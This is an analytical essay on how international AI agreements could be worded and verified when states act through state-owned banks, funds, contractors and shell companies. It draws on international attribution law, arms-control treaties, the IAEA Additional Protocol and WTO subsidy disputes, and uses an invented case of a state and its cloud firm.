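# Verifying international AI commitments when states act through nominally private companies

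## What has been promised on AI, and how a state can act through a private company

Governments have begun to make promises to one another about artificial intelligence (AI). Some concern a government's own conduct, such as keeping people in charge of its weapons, and others concern what it will tell its rivals when an AI system causes serious trouble. But companies do most of the work these promises cover. They train the models, buy the chips and run the data centers, and in many countries the state owns a share of these companies, lends to them or hires them. A government can therefore comply with the wording of a promise while a company it pays or directs does what rival governments thought the promise ruled out.

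The problem is older than AI. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have argued for decades over subsidies that reached exporters through state-owned banks and suppliers, and weapons inspectors have dealt with trading firms that bought parts for a government under a pretext. Most of the available experience comes from those disputes and inspections, because the AI agreements are recent and so far contain very little that anyone could check.

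### Verification, declarations and compute

Verification means the procedures one party uses to gather evidence of whether another is keeping a commitment. It seldom yields certainty. A satellite photograph, a customs record or a site visit makes compliance look more or less likely, and the parties decide how much confidence they need. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that countries that can check on each other can pursue shared safety commitments with greater confidence, which could widen the scope for cooperation between China and the United States.

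A goal has to be turned into a concrete claim before anyone can verify it. An inspector can check a promise to list every data centre above a certain size, but not a promise to develop AI responsibly. Shih and colleagues discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches to verification, and caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need further research and testing. The names suggest that the evidence comes from people with access, from technical proofs, or from the chips and data centres themselves.

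A declaration is a report that a state or company must file about its own activities, and that inspectors can then test. Under nuclear safeguards, for example, governments report their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and its inspectors compare the reports with what they find. If a state has to declare its data centres, somebody who discovers an unlisted one can show that the declaration is incomplete without also having to show that the data centre does something forbidden. But a declaration can only be false about matters it had to cover. If a state must list the government's data centres, and the missing one belongs to a company in which the government only holds shares, the list may still be true.

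In AI, "compute" means computing power, and in practice the specialised chips that train and run models and the data centres that hold them. Training a model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks takes far fewer chips for each user but a great many in total. Compute appeals to negotiators because it is physical. Only a handful of firms can make the most advanced chips, a large site draws as much electricity as a town, and nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy a file.

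Renting weakens this advantage because a customer can use chips in another country over the internet without importing or owning them. In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government can impose such export rules without a promise from any other. An agreement between governments has to cover both firms that hold chips and firms that only use them, and a state may be acting through either.

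### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The United States and China, which build the most advanced AI systems, held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written while the two governments were preparing a new dialogue, describes the Lima statement as the only concrete understanding on AI they had reached by then.

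The new dialogue dates from President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when the two leaders agreed that their governments should talk about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Specialists had modest expectations. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that mutually binding agreements "with real teeth" were probably out of reach for the moment. Sheehan recommended that each country improve its own safety practice and tell the other about it. On this view the talks do not require trust. American officials cannot rely on a Chinese assurance alone, but they can tell from a long technical conversation whether the other side has thought hard about a risk. This is useful but falls well short of verification,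 since a state can understand a risk thoroughly and still take it.

The first meeting took place in September during a round of trade consultations in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, Sheehan had warned against using the dialogue for a bargain in which China would offer more on safety in return for looser chip controls. The setting does not prove that anyone struck such a bargain, but it does mean that the same officials handle both AI and tariffs. A government that makes a safety promise in exchange for something else has little reason to honour more than its wording.

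Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results, with a three-sentence entry on AI in seventh place. The two sides establish an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", plan its next exchange for November, and agree to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House published the American version in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both wordings, which nearly match. However, the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and promises the next exchange "by" November, where the Chinese text has "in".

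Neither wording provides for verification through declarations, inspections or any other means, and neither defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report to the other. Neither wording mentions companies, although a serious incident could easily begin inside one, and a government might learn of it late or prefer to treat it as the firm's private business. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, while analysts saw some value in working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

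Before the leaders met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

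The November meeting in Shenzhen produced an understanding on military uses of AI. The details come from Bessent, who described it to the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November. His remarks, as carried by AsiaOne, contain two different promises. The first is that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The second is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picks a single target by itself would break the first promise but might not break the second. "Involved" is also vague, since an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds is arguably involved. A week later Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. Even a well-worded promise would be hard to verify, because the evidence lies in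 command procedures and software that no army shows to its rival.

The British government has proposed something more ambitious. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), sets out four guardrails:

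- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about what they know and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

In the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham called the guardrail on outside experts "independent verification" and suggested that the experts might work inside the AI laboratories. That goes beyond anything in the US-China texts. Liam Byrne, the MP questioning him, doubted how far the companies would cooperate, and said that Anthropic, an American AI developer, had recently redacted much of the evidence that an evaluator published about its safety work.

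The compact is still an initial proposal. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December 2026, and the Manchester summit falls on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). The compact's four guardrails are aimed at developers, and none deals with state ownership or state money. An expert inside a laboratory could find out whether it tests its models properly but might never learn who paid for the chips. Sheehan mentions a more ambitious idea, a non-proliferation treaty for AI, as an example of the schemes that his own approach sets aside for now.

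### What a commitment asks an accuser to prove

Future agreements could limit computing or training, impose safety duties, and set rules on state support. These commitments differ in how much an accuser has to prove about a government's involvement with a company.

A limit on computing might cap the size of a training run or require a state to register large data centres. Registration is milder because it does not restrict computing and only requires disclosure. If the promise covers every large data centre on the state's territory, an unregistered one breaks it, whether the owner is the army, a bank or a pair of entrepreneurs. Ownership matters when the data centre is in another country, because the accuser then has to connect the firm that runs it with the state that made the promise.

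Safety duties include testing a model before release, reporting incidents and giving outside experts access. Developers carry out these duties, so a state usually promises to make its developers comply. If a company releases an untested model and the regulator does nothing, the state has broken its own promise, and nobody needs to show that a minister ordered the release. It is harder to say how much failure breaks the promise, since a government that fines the company and tightens its rules has arguably kept it. This reasoning applies less well to military promises. An army is plainly part of the state, but if a contractor operates the weapon, the accuser may have to show that the contractor was acting for the state.

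State support means money, goods, guarantees or forgone revenue that a state gives, directly or through others, on terms a market would not offer. A government might promise to limit its support for AI, or merely to disclose it. Either promise covers a transaction only if the state is behind it. A private bank's cheap loan to a cloud company is state support if an official told the bank to make it, but not if the bank made it because it expects the company to prosper. If the government promised to disclose its support and left out a loan it had directed, it has broken that promise. Counting the company's chips would not help inspectors find out whether an official had directed the loan.

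A negotiator who doubts that anyone will ever prove a hidden link between a state and a company has good reason to prefer promises about the machines on a state's territory, whoever runs them. Such promises make a government answerable for firms it does not run, which governments with large private sectors may resist. They also do not help with subsidies or with sites abroad.

### The companies in between

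A state-linked intermediary is a legally separate company, fund or person through which a state pays for, directs or carries out an activity. Because such a company has its own name, accounts and contracts, its acts do not automatically count as the state's. Lawyers use the term "attribution" for treating private conduct as the conduct of a state.

State enterprises are the most visible kind because the government owns them openly. The usual argument is over whether they behave like a ministry or like any other business. An investment fund puts state money into companies, often for only a minority share, so each company still looks private. An affiliate is a company tied to another by shares or common control, and a chain of affiliates can put several names between a fund and a data centre. A contractor may have no state shareholder, only a state customer that pays for a service and specifies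 what it wants. A shell company has little or no business of its own and holds assets or signs contracts for someone else. A front company is a working business whose stated purpose hides what it does for a state. It may have staff, customers and real profits, which make it a better disguise than a shell company.

Money, hardware and instructions all pass through these intermediaries. Money can arrive as share purchases, loans, guarantees or an inflated contract price, and it generally leaves entries in someone's accounts. Hardware has shipping papers and serial numbers, and it draws power wherever it ends up. Instructions may leave no record, because an official can give them by telephone or appoint a director who already knows what the government wants. Some firms receive only one of the three. For example, a contractor may take state money for a specified job but buy its own chips, while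 a shell company may receive a shipment of chips on paper and pass it on the same day.

States of every political kind own, fund or invest in companies, mostly openly and for ordinary reasons. France owns the electricity company EDF, Singapore's government owns the investment company Temasek, and China has created national funds that invest in chipmakers. In the United States, the CIA helped set up In-Q-Tel, a venture investor that backs firms whose technology the intelligence agencies want, and in 2025 the federal government took a stake in the chipmaker Intel. A company's link to a state is therefore poor evidence of cheating, but inspectors can use it to identify where a promise could fail without any ministry appearing to break it.

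### An invented case

A numerical example with an imaginary country, State A, illustrates the problem. State A has promised to register every site with over 1,000 advanced chips and to disclose its financial support for AI computing. These are the companies involved.

| Name | What it is | Who owns or controls it |
|---|---|---|
| F | Investment fund | State A |
| H | Holding company | F owns 60% |
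| B | State bank | State A |
| C | Cloud firm, which rents out computing power | H owns 45%, B owns 15%, private founders own 40% |
| D | Foreign shell company | C, secretly |

F has a majority in H and can normally decide what H does. Nobody has a majority in C. Its founders can truthfully call it a private company in which the state's fund has an indirect minority interest, but a foreign diplomat could truthfully say that H and B together own more of it than the founders do. D does not appear in any published account of C's business. The facts do not show whether anyone in State A's government knows that D exists.

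Suppose first that C fills a building inside State A with 1,500 advanced chips and the register omits it. Proving the number of chips is enough to prove the breach, whoever owns C. Now suppose that D rents the same number of chips in a third country and C's engineers use them from home. State A can reply that the site is outside its territory, that D is a foreign company, and that it did not know about the site or D. If B also lent C the money for the rent at a low rate, State A may describe the loan as ordinary banking and leave it out of its disclosure. Whether any of these replies would succeed depends first on what "every site" and "its support" meant in the text that State A signed.

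## Word the commitment so that private firms fall inside it

State A promised to register every site with over 1,000 advanced chips. If the promise had covered "its sites" instead of "every site", an accuser could no longer prove a violation just by counting the 1,500 chips in cloud firm C's unregistered building. The accuser would also have to show that the law treats the building as State A's, and C's founders would respond with a share register that makes C look private.

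A commitment can bind the state's own conduct, or it can cover an activity wherever it happens within the state's reach. Only the first kind depends on attribution, and the rules of attribution make it narrower than it looks.

### When the law treats a company's conduct as the state's

The general rules come from the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly set up to codify international law. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts apply several of them as customary law, which binds states without their signature. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) collects the articles, the Commission's commentary and the decisions that refer to them.

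By default, a state is not responsible for private conduct. The Commission wanted to limit responsibility to what a state does as an organisation, and to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. The same rule mostly applies to the conduct of state-owned companies. Baetens (2021) explains that the home state is in principle not responsible for such a company unless a court lifts the corporate veil, disregarding the company's separate existence.

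Four of the Commission's articles matter most for AI companies. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, including ministries, courts, armies and provincial governments, is the state's own conduct, even when it is commercial. For example, if State A's defence ministry rents chips, that counts as State A renting them.

Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but to which national law gives some governmental authority, and only while they use that authority. The Commission says the size of the state's shareholding is not decisive. In the Commission's example of a railway company with police powers, the state is responsible for the company's policing but not for its ticket sales. So if State A's legislature let C license other firms' AI models, Article 5 would cover C's licensing decisions but not C's own training runs.

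Article 8 covers private persons who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, "in carrying out the conduct". That last requirement is hard to meet. The commentary cites cases from the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which dealt with claims arising from the 1979 revolution. In one, a state-owned oil company had in effect seized an American firm's property, but the tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran because nobody proved that Iran had used its ownership to direct it. In other cases, the evidence showed that a state had used its stake to bring about a particular result, and the tribunal attributed the company's conduct to the state.

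Courts can also look behind a company whose separate legal form is a mere device for fraud or evasion. That might let them look past D, the foreign shell that C secretly owns, to C itself, but it would not link C to State A.

Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini approved the occupation and Iranian authorities kept it going, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that this made the occupation an act of the Iranian state. Approval alone is generally not enough, so a minister who praises C's new model has not adopted the training run that produced it. But a government might well have adopted C's conduct if it discovered C's unregistered building, announced that it was a national project and kept using it.

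### Effective control and overall control

Most arguments about a state-backed AI company would be about how much state control Article 8 requires. The ICJ set a strict standard in its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States over the contras, rebels who were fighting the Nicaraguan government. The United States had financed, organised, trained and equipped the contras and had helped them choose targets, but the Court refused to treat everything they did as American conduct. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the contras committed abuses.

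In 1999 the UN tribunal that tried individuals for crimes in the Yugoslav wars proposed a looser test. Its appeals chamber held in the Duško Tadić case that "overall control" of an organised armed group was enough. The state had to help plan and supervise the group's military operations, not just finance and equip it, but it did not have to order each act. The chamber reasoned that states could otherwise escape responsibility by pointing to the lack of specific instructions.

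The ICJ rejected the overall control test in 2007, in Bosnia's case accusing Serbia of genocide at Srebrenica. It noted that the Yugoslavia tribunal, which had used the test, had jurisdiction over persons, not states, and said the test stretched the connection between a state and the wrongful act "almost to breaking point". An accuser must show that the state gave instructions or exercised effective control for each operation in which violations occurred.

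Suppose a state fund supplies nearly all of an AI company's money and a ministry gets it scarce chips, but the company's own researchers decide what to train, and they exceed an agreed limit on training. Under the effective control test, the accuser must show that an official ordered or controlled that training run. Proof of funding or dependence is not enough. The contras depended heavily on American support, but the International Court of Justice did not attribute their abuses to the United States.

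The looser test would help only if the state did more than provide money. A ministry representative who sits on the board and approves the research plan would be good evidence of overall control, but a state fund's passive shareholding would not. The strict test can help states evade their commitments, but it also protects ordinary investment. A government with stakes in two hundred start-ups can hardly know what each is training, and making it answer for all of them would discourage such investment.

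Both ICJ judgments also contain a way round the problem, which is to hold a state responsible for its own acts and omissions. The Court held the United States responsible for its own planning, direction and support, although it did not attribute the contras' abuses as a whole to the United States. It also found that Serbia had broken a separate duty to prevent genocide, although it did not attribute the Srebrenica massacre to Serbia. A treaty can apply the same principle by requiring states to prevent an activity or not to support it.

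Negotiators may also replace the general rules with their own. Under Article 55, the Commission's articles give way to special rules of international law, and *Special Rules of Attribution* explains that these can include rules on attribution. Negotiators have to make the replacement explicit, since the ICJ said in 2007 that the general rules apply unless states have clearly expressed something different. A treaty could, for instance, attribute to a party the acts of any company in which it holds most of the votes. This clause would be easy to apply when a company's ownership is simple, but a party could easily avoid it by making the ownership more complicated. State A would argue that H's and B's shares in C should not be added together, and other governments might keep their stakes at 49 per cent.

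The Energy Charter Treaty, which covers energy trade and investment, contains a milder version. Under the clause, as printed in Grasso's commentary, each party must ensure that any entity it sets up and entrusts with governmental authority uses that authority consistently with the treaty. A party must also not "encourage or require" a company with special privileges to act inconsistently with the treaty. Encouragement is much easier to prove than control. But the duty to ensure compliance covers only the use of governmental authority, which an ordinary AI developer does not have.

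### Treaties that cover private activity directly

Arms-control negotiators have mostly avoided having to attribute private conduct to a state by defining commitments in terms of the state's territory, jurisdiction and control. Article III of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (reprinted by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission) requires safeguards on all nuclear material in the peaceful activities of states without nuclear weapons. This covers activities on the state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or "under its control anywhere". The safeguards apply whether a ministry or a private university holds the uranium.

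Jurisdiction is the legal power to regulate, which a state has over its own territory and, to a more disputed extent, over its citizens and companies abroad. "Control anywhere" is meant to cover places such as a military base in another country. It is less useful for a data centre that D rents abroad, because the accuser would have to show that State A controls the activity there, which would restart the argument about attribution.

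Article IV of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention also covers activity on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control, but it requires the state to "prohibit and prevent" that activity. A government that bans private weapons work but doesn't enforce the ban fails to meet this duty. The convention makes states responsible for private laboratories that do such work, but it has no inspectorate to find them.

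Article VII of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention is more detailed. Each party must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids states to do, and must pass criminal laws to enforce this. It must also apply those laws to its own nationals anywhere in the world. This last duty covers only natural persons, so it applies to a chemist who moves abroad but not to a subsidiary that a company sets up there. A similar duty in an AI agreement would cover C's engineers and D's directors who are citizens of State A, but not D itself.

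The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 goes further than any of these. Article VI was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to keep space for governments, and the United States, which wanted room for companies. It makes states internationally responsible for "national activities" in space even when private firms carry them out, and it requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities by the appropriate state. In effect the treaty attributes the company's activity to the state, so an accuser does not have to prove that the government was careless. Governments have responded by licensing launches and satellites. The treaty's weakness is that it does not define "national activities". When a firm registered in one country operates from a second with money from a third, each government can claim that another is responsible, and D's owners would welcome the same uncertainty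 about computing.

A more recent authority is the ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on what states must do about greenhouse gases, many of which come from private companies. The Court held that a state may be responsible for failing to exercise due diligence, for example by not adopting the laws and regulations needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction, even if those emissions are not treated as the state's own. The opinion is not binding and rests on environmental law, so it creates no duty to regulate AI laboratories. But it confirms that a duty to regulate works as the drafter would hope, because the breach is the state's own failure to act. The drawback is a less definite standard. An accuser must show what a diligent government would have done, and a government that passed a mediocre law and enforced it half-heartedly will have some defence.

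### The Additional Protocol's rule for research

Nuclear negotiators faced almost the same drafting problem when they turned from material to research. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sought wider powers, and in 1997 its member states finished a Model Additional Protocol for countries to adopt alongside their existing safeguards agreements. Article 2 lists what a state must report, including research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material. Such research may need only a few scientists and a workshop, and a government may not know about it. Article 2 deals with it in three ways:

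- If the state funds, specifically authorises or controls the research, or somebody carries it out on the state's behalf, the state must describe it and give its location. This applies to research "anywhere", including abroad.
- If the research has no such link to the state, the state must make "every reasonable effort" to supply the same information, but only for work on enrichment, reprocessing and the treatment of certain nuclear waste, and only inside its own borders.
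- Other private research, such as reactor design or fuel fabrication, does not have to be reported.

Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, reconstructed how this came about. The IAEA's secretariat first proposed that states report all such research "to the extent known" to them. Germany objected that many separate bodies in industry and science planned and paid for nuclear work, and that much of it needed no licence. Japan doubted that governments could vouch for what private firms told them. Some states wanted to make the whole duty subject to national law, but the secretariat replied that a state could then neutralise the protocol through its own legislation. Most speakers, including the United States, opposed moving private research to the weaker clause, but the chairman's next draft did so, and nobody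 objected at the following meetings.

Mexico complained that "every reasonable effort" was imprecise and could create loopholes. Britain and the chairman insisted that it was a serious obligation. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude from the record that a state cannot use its own legislation, current or future, as grounds for withholding information. But the protocol does not list the efforts a state must make, so it is hard to tell when a state has done too little.

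### What the same rule would do to AI laboratories

Applying this split to large training runs would be a mistake. The negotiators used it for research without nuclear material, and the material stayed under safeguards whoever held it. In AI, the closest counterpart to nuclear material is a large stock of advanced chips, which an inspector can count, and the counterpart to research without material is work on algorithms, which may need little computing and leave few traces.

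If negotiators overlooked the difference and applied the protocol's wording to "research on training advanced AI models", the weaker clause would cover privately funded laboratories and therefore much of the most advanced work, because private companies do it. The state would only have to ask a laboratory for information and be able to show that it had asked. If the laboratory refused, citing trade secrets, the state might still have kept its promise.

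The wording covers only research activities that the state funds. If a laboratory had one defence contract, the contracted project would have to be declared, but the company's commercial training run would not, even if it used the same engineers and chips. Accountants can separate the two on paper, but the ministry's money pays for staff and equipment that both projects use.

State shareholdings would cause more trouble, because when the fund F puts money into H and H buys shares in C, it is unclear whether State A has "funded" C's research. During the negotiations, Britain read the clause as covering all research linked in any way to the state, and the chairman agreed. That reading would cover C, but it appears only in the meeting records, so a drafter who wants it should put it in the text.

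The chairman's earlier draft covered research that the state "authorized", but the final text covers only research that it "specifically authorized". Under the final wording, a permit for a particular training run would count, but an ordinary business licence would not. A government would therefore owe full information about large training runs if it licensed each one, but only reasonable efforts if it left its laboratories alone. A treaty on AI safety should not reward governments for leaving laboratories alone.

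Two features of Article 2 are still worth copying for research that needs little computing. First, its stronger clause applies beyond the state's borders. If the state bank B lent C the money to rent chips through D, the research done on them is arguably state-funded, and State A would have to declare it even though the chips are in another country. The accuser has to prove a payment, which is usually easier than proving control. Second, Article 2 creates a duty, though a soft one, covering private work that a government may not know about. A list of minimum steps would make this duty firmer. These could include a law requiring laboratories to report, a penalty for not reporting and a yearly request to each known developer.

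### The scope of the 2025 draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft agreement. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop work towards AI far more capable than people. Scher and colleagues belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers such AI likely to cause human extinction. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to sign. Most governments would find the limits drastic, but the scope clauses could serve a much milder agreement.

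In the central clause, each party agrees not to conduct training runs of more than 10^24 operations (the individual calculations that chips perform) and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them. Runs above 10^22 operations must be reported and approved in advance, whether the party or a private entity conducts them. The chip clause requires each party to ensure that all clusters in its jurisdiction with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, are in declared facilities. Private owners may keep their chips if they accept monitoring.

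C's building would break the chip clause, and an accuser could allege this without mentioning F, H or B. If its 1,500 chips were H100s, it would hold nearly a hundred times the permitted amount. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. At the same efficiency, C could pass the reporting threshold of 10^22 in under two hours and the ban at 10^24 in about eight days.

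The site that D rents abroad is harder to cover. The chip clause makes the host country responsible for it, if the host has joined. If it has not, the draft relies mainly on keeping chips out of such countries. The training clause is more useful because it applies to entities. C is an entity within State A's jurisdiction, so State A is responsible for any run that C carries out on D's chips, wherever the chips are. State A will reply that D conducted the run, and the treaty's definitions of its main terms do not include "entity" or "conduct". It would help to add that a company conducts a run if it orders the run, pays for it or supplies the people who carry it out.

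For research, the draft is much stricter than the Additional Protocol. Each party must prohibit and prevent banned research by any entity in its jurisdiction, with no softer rule for private laboratories, and must not fund, host or supervise such research itself. The notes to this clause describe a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and each government is meant to answer for its own part. The draft keeps "reasonable efforts" in the chip clause, for monitoring sales of chips in quantities too small to count as a cluster. That is about the right place for it, since no government can track every chip. The ban on research seems overambitious, because a government can close a data centre but can't promise with much confidence that nobody on its territory will think of a banned algorithm and test it.

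### Matching the wording to the promise

The commitment should be worded around the facts an accuser is most likely to be able to prove. For computing, that is a location or an amount. For safety duties, it is a regulator's failure to act, and for state support, it is a payment.

| Commitment | Wording | What an accuser must show |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on computing, or a register of sites | Covers everyone on the state's territory or under its jurisdiction or control, above a stated number of chips or operations | The site or the training run exists and is over the number |
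| Use of chips abroad | Covers companies and people based in the state who order, pay for or carry out the computing, and separately binds the host country | Someone based in the state did one of these things |
| Safety duties of developers | The state must license and supervise developers, with a list of minimum steps | The state left out a step |
| Research that needs little computing | Full information if the state pays, and listed efforts for the rest | A payment, or a missing effort |
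| Military use | Covers the armed forces and any contractor that works for them | The contractor was working for the armed forces |
| State support | Covers support from a list of named bodies, from any company they control, and from anyone acting on their instructions | The money came from one of these |

The entry for computing abroad is included because C's engineers use D's chips from home. A promise about using chips covers them because they are in State A, but a promise about sites does not. If an agreement covers both holding and using chips, D has much less to offer.

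A promise about state support still has to specify which money is the government's, and a list of names makes that easier. If State A's annex named F and B, B's cheap loan to C would have to be disclosed whether or not C was a private company. State A could still ask an unlisted private bank to make the next loan, and the accuser would then have to prove that the bank was acting for the government.

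## Decide whether a company is acting for the state

Suppose state bank B stops lending to cloud firm C, and a private bank, P, makes the next cheap loan. State A owns no shares in P, and P's managers say they made the loan because they expect C to prosper. Anyone who accuses State A of concealing its support has to show that the government was responsible for the loan. Trade lawyers have argued for more than twenty years about what evidence would show this.

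Their arguments concern the WTO's Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures, which took effect in 1995. The agreement limits subsidies and lets an importing country charge an extra tariff, called a countervailing duty, to cancel out a foreign subsidy that harms its own producers. Officials in the importing country investigate the foreign producers and publish their reasons, and the exporting country can ask a WTO panel to review those reasons. The losing side could once appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members.

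### Three kinds of giver

Article 1.1(a)(1) of the agreement covers financial contributions, such as loans, grants, share purchases, tax exemptions and cheap goods. An investigator has to ask who gave the contribution, and the questions come in a fixed order:

1. Is the giver part of the government itself, like a ministry?
2. If not, is it a public body, meaning an entity that "possesses, exercises or is vested with governmental authority"?
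3. If it is neither, it is a private body. Did the government entrust or direct it to do something that governments would normally do?

A contribution that passes this test is a subsidy only if it also leaves the recipient better off than the market would.

The investigator has to prove much more at the third question. If B is a public body, all its loans are contributions by State A, and the investigator doesn't have to find out why B made a particular one. If P is a private body, the investigator must connect the government to the particular loan. Governments have therefore fought hardest over which bodies are public and which are private.

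### State banks and state suppliers

In 2007 the US Commerce Department began investigating Chinese steel pipe, woven sacks and off-road tyres. The manufacturers had bought steel, rubber and petrochemicals from companies majority-owned by the Chinese state, and the tyre makers had also borrowed from state-owned banks. The department treated the suppliers and the banks as public bodies.

For the suppliers, it relied mainly on majority state ownership. In earlier cases it had considered five factors: state ownership, officials on the board, government control of the company's activities, pursuit of government policies, and whether a statute had created the company.

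China challenged the duties in WTO dispute DS379. The panel agreed with the United States that a public body was any entity a government controlled, and it regarded majority ownership as strong and possibly decisive evidence of control. In March 2011 the Appellate Body reversed that interpretation. It reasoned in the WTO's *United States* (2011) that governments and public bodies must have something essential in common, because the agreement uses the single word "government" for both. The essential feature of a government is its authority to regulate and supervise people, which a shareholder does not have. The Appellate Body also found support in Article 5 of the International Law Commission's articles, which covers companies that national law has given governmental powers.

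On this view, government control of a company is evidence that it is a public body, but does not by itself make it one. An investigator may infer that the company exercises governmental authority if there are many formal signs of control and the government has used that control in a meaningful way. A majority government shareholding alone does not prove even meaningful control.

The Appellate Body therefore rejected the Commerce Department's findings on the suppliers, but it did not rule that they were private companies. The department's evidence was insufficient because it had asked about ownership but not about the other four of its own five factors.

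The department had made a stronger case about the banks. China's Commercial Banking Law required them to lend "under the guidance of State industrial policies". The government appointed the chief executives of their head offices, and the Communist Party had significant influence over the choice. The Bank of China had told investors in its global share offering that the law required banks to take government policy into account in their lending. The Appellate Body upheld the finding that the banks were public bodies, "whether or not we would have reached the same conclusion". That qualification matters to anyone who wants to borrow the case law, because WTO judges decide whether an investigator has explained a finding adequately and may uphold one they would not have made.

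### Whether control should be enough

The United States understandably objected to this test because a government that owns a company can give it instructions "behind closed doors" and then point out that no statute gives the company any authority. The panel had worried about the same thing.

The Appellate Body replied that judges must read a treaty in good faith, so they cannot choose a meaning on the assumption that one party is trying to evade it. It added that the agreement already has a clause against evasion, which covers private bodies that a government entrusts or directs. It also said that if control were enough, investigators could skip that clause and call any firm with some connection to the state a public body.

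The appeal to good faith is sound advice for judges, but it does not bind negotiators, who want verification because a party might cheat and are free to write a control test into the text. The clause on private bodies does not help much either, since it covers only instructions that an investigator can prove, and the American complaint was that instructions leave no trace. The concern about covering too many firms is more persuasive. Under a pure control test, a government with majority stakes in dozens of ordinary businesses would be responsible for every discount they gave. That breadth might be acceptable for the narrow purpose of disclosing support for AI computing.

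### The second round over Chinese suppliers

In 2012 China opened another dispute, DS437, over further American duties. The panel found in 2014 that the Commerce Department had again relied only on ownership or control, in 12 investigations, and the United States did not appeal that finding. The department then redid its analysis. It asked the Chinese government about the suppliers' owners, managers and decisions, and received answers in five of the 12 investigations.

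It also relied on a memorandum about the Chinese economy. The memorandum described a governmental function, upholding the "socialist market economy" that China's constitution prescribes, including a leading role for state companies. It then listed signs that the government used companies for this purpose. Chinese officials gave the companies benefits and expected them to serve policy goals. They kept the state's shareholdings large enough to preserve control, managed competition through state companies, supervised those companies through a special agency and controlled their appointments. The Communist Party had committees inside the companies.

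The department concluded that any Chinese company in which the state had a controlling stake was a public body. A company in which the state had a significant minority stake might be one if it was also subject to industrial plans, and a company with no state shareholder might be one if the government meaningfully controlled it.

China objected that upholding an economic system has nothing to do with selling steel to a pipe maker. It wanted investigators to show a "clear logical connection" between the governmental function and the transaction. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected this argument in July 2019. It held that investigators must examine the company's core characteristics and its relationship with the government, but need not tie each sale to a governmental function. The majority said China's test would blur the difference between a public body and a private one acting under government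 direction.

The Appellate Body also rejected the American definition of a public body as any entity that a government meaningfully controlled. Such control was still only evidence that an entity was a public body. The United States had now lost the argument about the definition in three disputes, including one over Indian steel, but its findings on the Chinese suppliers stood.

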